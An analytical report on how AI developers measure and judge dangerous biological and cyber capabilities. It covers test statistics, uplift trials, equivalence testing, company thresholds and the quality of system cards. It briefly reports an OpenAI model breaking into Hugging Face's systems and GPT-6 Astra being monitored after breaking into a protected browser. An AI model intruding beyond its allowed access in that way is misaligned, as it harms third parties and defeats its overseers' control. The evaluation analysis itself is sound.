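When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Subtracting one average from the other and treating the errors as unrelated ignores this. Miller recommends finding the difference on each question first and then averaging the differences. The standard error of the result is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

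where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions.

GPT-6 Astra's VCT score is 3.8 points higher than GPT-5.5's. The margin of error on that difference would be about 7.7 points if the two scores' errors were unrelated, and 5.4 points if their correlation were 0.5. The lead would be statistically significant only if the correlation were above about 0.76. Readers can't do this calculation from the two averages alone, so Miller wants developers to publish the paired differences and correlations too.

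The same reasoning shows how many questions a test needs. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A comparison has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions. On the same assumptions, a test the length of VCT could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, and a 60-question test could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points.

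### Zero successes

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with n failures, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A result of 0 in 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. For very small n the shortcut gives a limit that is slightly too high. For 0 in 10 it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

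GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test. Even if those seven are a fair sample of challenges that hard, the model might still be able to solve up to 35% of such challenges.

A rate of 10% is not reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1%. They would need about 30,000 such attempts to show that a bad outcome happens less than 1 time in 10,000, the kind of guarantee Apollo Research had in mind.

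Even those numbers hold only if the attempts are independent and cover the range of tasks in the threat model. Thirty failures at one task set a limit for that task only, and only with the prompts and tools the testers used. Poor elicitation can therefore make the limit far too low.

### What the Active Site trial could detect

When Hong and colleagues planned Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners, they assumed that 18.8% of people with only the internet would complete all three core tasks, compared with 40.4% of people with models. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had 90% power, with roughly 14 successes in the internet-only group and 31 in the model group.

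Five of the 76 people without models succeeded, as did four of the 77 with them. The planners had expected 58.5% of the internet-only group to assemble the DNA correctly, but only 18% did. In a companion survey, forecasters predicted a 12% success rate on the full sequence and specialists predicted 27%. Both were closer than the planners' estimate but still far from the result.

Power depends heavily on the number of successes. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If models had almost doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it. Even for an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, the power was 73%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers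 replaced the test in their original plan with an exact one better suited to small counts, and a rough calculation for that test gives about 25% power for an odds ratio of 2.

The confidence intervals are more informative than the label "not significant". The success rate with models was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

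So the trial did rule out the gain of nearly 22 points that its planners expected, and the 15-point gain that Righetti, in the post for METR, gives as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Both are far outside the interval. But a gain of 5 points is inside it, and among 1,000 similar people that would mean 50 more who could complete the sequence.

### Why the pooled estimate counts for less

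Hong and colleagues later estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They used a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. Under this model, the probability of any benefit was about 86%.

The pooled analysis adds information because people who failed the full sequence often succeeded at part of it. It suggests that a small benefit is more likely than not and that a very large one is unlikely. But the answer depends heavily on the method. For the three core tasks together, the raw ratio was 0.79, while the pooled analysis estimated it at 1.32.

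The main reason for caution is that the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. When a planned test finds nothing, researchers can usually try several reasonable alternatives, and some will look more favourable by chance. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by comparing four versions of the statistical model, which broadly agreed on the pooled effect, and they labelled the analysis as post hoc. Still, five tasks are a weak basis for generalising to a "typical" task. The estimate is best used as a prediction to test in the next trial.

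In a planned analysis of the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Leaving out people who dropped out can also undo the balance that random assignment created.

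### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

"No significant difference" means only that chance could explain the result. A very small trial will nearly always produce this finding, whatever the model can do. To claim that a model gives no meaningful help, a developer needs an equivalence test.

Let d be the success rate with the model minus the rate without it. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin Δ, the smallest gain that would worry them. They then test two assumptions, that d is at least Δ and that d is at most −Δ. If the data contradict both, the researchers can call the groups equivalent. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. A safety claim only requires evidence against the first assumption, because a model that lowers attackers' success rate is not a danger.

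With a margin of 10 points, the Active Site result would pass, because the upper end of its 95% interval is 6.9 points. It would fail with a margin of 5 points, and also if the margin were a doubling of the success rate, since the ratio could be as high as 2.62. These margins are only illustrations, because a real margin should be chosen before the result is known. The right margin depends on the threat model, especially how many people might try and how much harm one success could do.

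Ruling out a small gain requires a large study. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, researchers would need about 530 people per group to have a 95% chance of showing that the gain is below 5 percentage points. Active Site had about one-seventh as many per group.

### Trials with eight to ten people per group

Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the trial's result for Claude Opus 4 as significant and its result for Claude Sonnet 4 as not significant. Yet the Sonnet 4 group scored 1.7 times as high as the control group, so the non-significant result does not show that Sonnet 4 gave no uplift.

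A trial with ten people per group has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. If the scores of individual plans had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a gain of about 20 points. On the same assumption, the confidence interval around Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 would run from roughly 1.6 to 4. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below it. An equivalence test would hardly help, because even if two groups of ten had identical averages, the trial could rule out only gains above about 12 points.

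The problem is worse when the outcome is only success or failure. If nobody in a control group of ten succeeds, at least five of the ten people with the model must succeed for the difference to be significant in a standard two-sided test. If nobody with the model succeeds either, the true success rate with the model could still be as high as 26%.

Small trials can reveal very large effects, but their statistically significant results tend to overstate the size of those effects. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed observation to significance tests, but even they add that this does not make small studies sufficient. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, accepts that small studies can be valuable but warns evaluators not to overstate what they show.

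### Recent guidance

Like OpenAI in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They therefore recommend designing studies with 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and running equivalence tests whenever a result is not statistically significant. They also want researchers to report results with and without corrections for multiple tests, a practice that would have made the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial easier to settle.

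*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends registering plans in advance and suggests considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect. It tells researchers not to look for new measures after the first ones show no effect. But it sets the p-value threshold for new claims that AI has an effect at 0.005 instead of 0.05. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 70% more participants.

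The stricter rule suits a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, where a false positive could mislead many employers. It doesn't suit a weapons trial, where it would make real uplift easier to dismiss. In such a trial, a developer claiming safety should have to show that any uplift is below a margin fixed in advance.

Official guidance has concentrated on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, describes voluntary practices, including how to analyse and report results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on that draft. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to use power analysis to judge whether a test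 has enough questions, and says that human baselines should be statistically robust. Its document does not cover uplift trials or how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for when a negative result is strong enough to support a safety claim.

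## From a test score to a danger threshold

A developer that knows a model's score and its margin of error still has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define that threshold by what a model could do or help people do, and none of them specifies a score that is enough to determine whether a model has reached it.

### The thresholds and where they came from

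The table paraphrases the definitions, using the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly helps stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None |
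| OpenAI High | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
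| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic began in September 2023 with "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as biological skill that could help someone create a weapon. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In October 2024 Anthropic set out separate "capability thresholds" for weapons and for automated AI research.

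OpenAI originally said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but it changed that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It has since dropped the low and medium levels, and safeguards no longer lower a model's rating. OpenAI can release a model rated High if it judges the safeguards good enough.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It used to list advanced cyberattacks as a possible danger for which it could not yet specify a threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that in April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and added safeguards, while Claude Mythos Preview, which did better on the same simulated company network, triggered no rule at Anthropic. Anthropic did keep Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*), a stricter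 response than OpenAI's. But because Anthropic had no threshold, outsiders had no published rule to hold it to.

### Why a score cannot settle the question

Thresholds use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which leave a lot to judgement, so two people could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Laws in California and New York set a far lower minimum for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

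OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests, and it bases those for novice-level skills on how well experts do. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, the threshold is 31%, OpenAI's estimate of the score that a virologist at the 80th percentile would get. But OpenAI's High level concerns what novices could do with a model's help, so using this threshold requires assuming that a model as good as a strong virologist would enable a novice to create a known threat. Active Site's laboratory trial counts against that assumption. Beginners in the trial used OpenAI's o3, which had already scored 43.8% on VCT, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people without models.

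OpenAI therefore does not rate a model on the numbers alone. Under its framework, a rating also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". GPT-6 Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four novice-level biology tests, but two of those three may be saturated. OpenAI decided to "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

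Anthropic's policy gives the company even more room, because it no longer names the tests that would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, a developer should make "a compelling argument" that its model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, CB-2 might already cover "many models", because they give significant help to people working on new weapons. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, arguing that the literal wording does not match the risk it has in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. That may well be the sensible reading, but a threshold cannot do much to constrain the company that wrote it if the result depends on how the company interprets the wording.

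OpenAI measures a model's biological help against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common, so a new model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what free rival models already offer. This stops the threshold from rising as capable models spread. However, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer, and finds that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

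### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers have mostly dealt with this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous when they cannot show otherwise. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after the result of a weapons-planning trial fell just below the company's limit. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards the following month, as its models approached the level it calls High. It later said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached that level, but applied the safeguards anyway.

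In biology these ratings have stayed provisional. Almost a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether a given model had passed CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, records the somewhat firmer judgement that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the threshold.

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra went differently. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. By 1 September, the company's experts had watched the model break into a protected browser and operating system, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold.

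So the precaution was justified, and OpenAI knew it within four weeks. Nobody can settle a biological rating that way, because someone would have to make the weapon. Biology ratings may stay provisional as long as developers rely on proxies.

Even the highest rating did not determine whether OpenAI would release Astra. Under its 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it in mid-August. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections, concluded that they reduced the risk enough, and released the model on 3 September. That conclusion was a separate judgement about safeguards, which no capability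 test could have provided.

### From yes-or-no thresholds to an overall argument

In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It warned, in a passage Zhang quotes, that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The same month, it rewrote its policy around "Risk Reports". According to AI News, the company is to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers its models' abilities, the threat scenarios and the safeguards, and some will be reviewed externally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure.

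OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Safety cases are structured arguments about risk, used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines so far deal more with training models than with weapons. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

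An overall argument suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no test because it can take account of safeguards and doesn't force a company to claim certainty about a threshold that nobody can locate. But it is also much easier for a company to fit to the conclusion it wants. Outsiders can see when a company breaks a promise to act at a fixed score. If the company has instead promised a compelling argument, it can nearly always produce some argument, and outsiders then have to dispute its quality, as reviewers of Anthropic's CB-2 decision have done.

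### Putting numbers on expected harm

Numbers would make such arguments easier to check. The proposal by Anterola and colleagues to harmonise thresholds relies on a method from Murray and colleagues (2025), which divides a threat scenario into stages and multiplies together the probability of passing each stage, given success at all the earlier ones. Some stages can be passed in more than one way. For example, an intruder might get in by deceiving an employee, with probability a, or by exploiting a flaw, with probability b. If the two are independent, the probability of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

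Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, small doubts about individual stages can change the overall estimate a lot. For one type of criminal attack, the stage estimates that Anterola and colleagues borrow give an overall chance of success of about 8.4%. Varying just two of them, the chances of moving between machines and of getting data out, gives overall chances ranging from about 5% to about 12%.

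Next comes the comparison with a world without AI. With N attempts a year, a chance P that each succeeds and average harm h from each success, the extra harm is

ΔH = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀),

where 1 marks the values with AI, 0 the values without it, and the sum covers every type of attack. The factor s represents access. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service, lower for one limited to vetted users, and possibly above 1 for one that anyone can download.

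Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to about $68 billion of extra harm a year. Access restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public release to bring that harm below $1 billion. This framing is useful because it shows what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often criminals pass identity checks.

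The dollar figures themselves deserve little weight. The authors say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the model leaves out AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, whereas developers' thresholds describe sophisticated attacks. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a law about single incidents, but the estimate is a yearly total.

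### A shared minimum threshold

The lowest threshold Anterola and colleagues propose is that a model can complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, at all. They do not base the trigger on the dollar estimate. Every developer would test with the same setup, a budget of 100 million tokens, and a number of attempts fixed in advance. A model that completed the attack would need stronger safeguards, whichever company built it. Higher thresholds would cover finding new flaws independently and breaking into well-defended targets.

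To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, the rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. That safeguard does nothing, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success would be enough to trigger the rule, and a developer that ran fewer attempts would be less likely to see one. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger it 40% of the time in 10 attempts and 92% of the time in 50. Every developer therefore has to run the same number of attempts.

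The proposal would still improve on incompatible company definitions, because an outside tester could check it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which completed the network once in ten attempts, would presumably have crossed the threshold before the company published the weights. But no existing body could enforce such a rule. California can penalise a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but not for missing a shared standard. The threshold also depends on the difficulty of the network AISI happened to build. With a harder network, models would have reached the threshold later, and nothing in the harm model justifies choosing one network over the other.

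For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number, a conclusion that is probably more useful than a guess would have been. The three companies word their lower thresholds similarly, but existing tests concentrate on information and troubleshooting, and there are no agreed tests for the later stages of an attack.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have since suggested common limits on ability based on a much more general measure, perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It could help to decide which models need close inspection, but it does not measure weapons-related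 abilities specifically.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A more modest approach would be to predict the result of an uplift trial instead of the harm from an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression,

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is the uplift ratio that trials have measured, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift changes with that score. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores within days, and run a full trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worryingly high.

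Fitting the equation takes more trials than it has benchmarks, but comparable trials are rare. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial gave ratios of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so these two ratios can't show whether the relationship is real.

Predicting uplift from benchmark scores would also require information about the task. Models of the same generation made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems, but made no measurable difference to whether novices completed the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory. An equation based only on the models' scores would predict the same uplift in both cases. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether results on one predict results on another. They would accept a safe substitute task if it explained more than a quarter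 of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could still leave most of the variation unexplained. The method may become useful if researchers repeat the same trial with successive models, but there is not enough data yet.

### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

Where data are missing, developers rely on expert judgement, and the Active Site trial was a rare chance to test that judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

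| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual result, although the groups were too small to show that virologists are worse forecasters in general. They know the work best, but may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. This is a problem for hazard assessments because developers ask similar specialists how much a model would help a novice.

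The survey also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

A small change was reasonable because the trial tested beginners using the models of mid-2025, while the question covered outbreaks caused by anyone in a later year, including by laboratory accident. Forecasters still thought that such trials were relevant. If a repeat found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%. They did not expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7% in 2026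 and 11% in 2030.

These answers come closer than any benchmark to linking a test result with a risk, but no one can check the outbreak estimates. Even a century of records could not distinguish a yearly chance of 0.3% (about one event in 333 years) from one of 0.2% (about one in 500). Before the results came out, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may be conformity. Such forecasts are best for showing how much a trial result should change someone's mind, but they are too uncertain to support a rule such as "release if the risk is below 0.1%".

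### Precaution when measurement is weak

The argument for precaution starts from the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose safeguards cost C and have a probability p of preventing a catastrophe that would cost L. They are worth having if

p > C / L.

If safeguards cost $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a 0.1% probability of catastrophe is enough to justify the safeguards. No current biology test could show that the probability is lower. A developer can also remove unnecessary safeguards later, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

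Precaution also gives developers a reason to measure better. If an unclear result means expensive safeguards, a company that believes its model is harmless has an incentive to pay for a trial that could show it. Without this precaution, developers could save money by running weak tests and treating unclear results as reassuring.

These precautions have drawbacks, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Part of this was a response to an OpenAI model breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rather than to Astra's test results. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. This is a serious objection in cybersecurity, because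 slowing defenders down can increase the harm from attacks.

Another problem with the inequality is that a large enough L would justify safeguards for nearly any model, whatever the tests found. If every new model received the same rating as a precaution, the rating would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest, and there would be little point in testing for it.

Developers avoid this problem partly by being less cautious at the higher biological thresholds, where the consequences for them are greater. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because it might have that ability, but concluded that it need not treat it as Critical because it scored below the warning level on all four tests now used for that threshold. Those tests are narrow proxies with provisional warning levels, so they are a weak basis for ruling out Critical ability. The cyber rating is an important exception,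 because OpenAI accepted considerable delay there before it was sure.

Precaution seems right for safeguards such as filters and user checks, which are easy to reverse and impose little burden compared with the possible harm. Stopping a model's development on the same evidence is harder to justify, but a company that declines to stop should give positive reasons for thinking the model safe, not just point to a lack of alarming scores. Provisional ratings also need conditions for ending them. OpenAI says that laboratory trials could change Astra's biology rating, but it does not specify in the system card what result would be enough.

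## Whether published reports support laboratories' conclusions

Because a danger rating depends so much on a company's judgement, outsiders need to see how the company reached it. Most have only the system card as evidence. A careful reader can use it to check whether a model outscored experts, how large the margins of error are, and whether the conclusion follows from the results, but not whether the company ran the tests as described or left out others it ran.

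Readers can seldom repeat the tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depend on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Such limits are common across the industry, and Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about test material in the training data.

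Small details of a test's setup can also change how a score should be read. By September 2026 Anthropic had updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% with the old software, but trailed it by 55% to 59% with the new software. Anthropic published both sets of scores, so readers can see that a gap of three or four points on this test means little.

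### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about each automated chemical or biological test. It builds on a checklist by Luca Righetti, the critic of OpenAI's o1 tests, and its authors took comments from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: the ability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would indicate danger or safety, and an example question.
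- Test construction: the number and format of the questions, and how people or software graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability.
- Performance: typical and best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baselines: who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none.
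- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions for future models, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any disagreements.

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion fully, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. On the second criterion, a report gets half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and disclose whether the developer chose them before running the test. In an invented example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot at an expert level. A higher score would only be a reason for more testing.

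Only information in the report itself counts, even if the developer has published more elsewhere. A developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the report.

STREAM grades only the reporting of tests, so a thorough description of a bad test could get full marks. It also doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift trials, which limits its use for judgements that depend mainly on experts' impressions.

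### How three reports fared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before the standard existed. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

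Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. However, no report gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The VCT comparison gives the model an advantage, because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores suggest that the model is roughly level with experts, while Google DeepMind's comparison showed only that it was somewhat better than its predecessor.

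In the o3 report, OpenAI reported the same VCT score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a version with a single right answer to each question. SecureBio later tested both on the harder version, where the model has to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. o3 had probably improved on o1 in ways the easier version did not show. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the scores might be close to the test's ceiling.

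All three graders helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might score the same reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They also chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so reports from the industry as a whole would probably score lower.

### From scores to a claim of safety

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that even when the same three companies published scores, they mostly did not explain why those scores meant a model was safe or what scores would have changed their minds.

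The o3 report is the strongest example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implied that they could not yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. One was close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it did not give them.

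The cyber reports had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models did not solve professional-level hacking puzzles often enough to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI did not specify what success rate would be dangerous. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, and Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

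Anthropic also changed how it used LAB-Bench, a biology test, without explaining why. It had called Sonnet 3.7's results saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but for the Claude 4 models it reported scores below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman suspected that weak elicitation also made the published scores too low. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic scored 0.24 with Sonnet 3.7, while METR had scored 0.51 with an older version of Sonnet. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic had cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable and Stein-Perlman had picked out the worst examples of elicitation.

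The reports in these examples lacked an argument for their conclusions, but that does not show that the models were dangerous. OpenAI's conclusion about o3 may well have been right, since Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit from o3 and similar models on its core tasks. But OpenAI could not have relied on that trial, because it began after o3's release.

### How far the criticism applies in 2026

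The criticism now applies much less to assessments of whether models can help novices with known weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic treat their strongest models as able to do so and rely on safeguards to keep the risk down.

Companies' disclosures about those safeguards can have the same gap. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards against misuse and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind's report did not mention that the company used filters to block harmful answers, and xAI did not explain what its "filters" were.

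The Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra is a clear improvement because OpenAI explained in plain terms what the model could do. However, a claim that a model has an ability is much easier to support than a claim that it lacks one.

Companies still make claims of the second kind about novel weapons. OpenAI publishes a warning level for each of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model is Critical in biology, so readers know which scores would have concerned the company. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks CB-2 ability is harder to assess because it isn't determined by any score.

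### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says a model has the CB-2 capability if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not have this capability. In the system card for Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic had already described the same judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

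The automated tests do not support the conclusion on their own. Anthropic sets a "notable" level for each test, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it on both tests relevant to CB-2. In the RNA test, its predictions beat the 90th percentile of the 57 human participants, and one of its eight runs beat the best participant. In the other test, the model predicted whether altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble. Using only its own reasoning, it did better than a simple application of a specialised protein model, though Anthropic had no human scores for comparison. Anthropic considers both skills necessary but not sufficient for designing new agents, so its conclusion depends on what people found when they used the model.

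Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model provided rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, which is close to the definition of CB-2. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved experts meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

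The testers also reported that the model seldom had original ideas and tended to build on a user's framing instead of challenging it. It sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, and its estimates were overconfident. Users often needed expertise to catch these mistakes, which is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace an expert.

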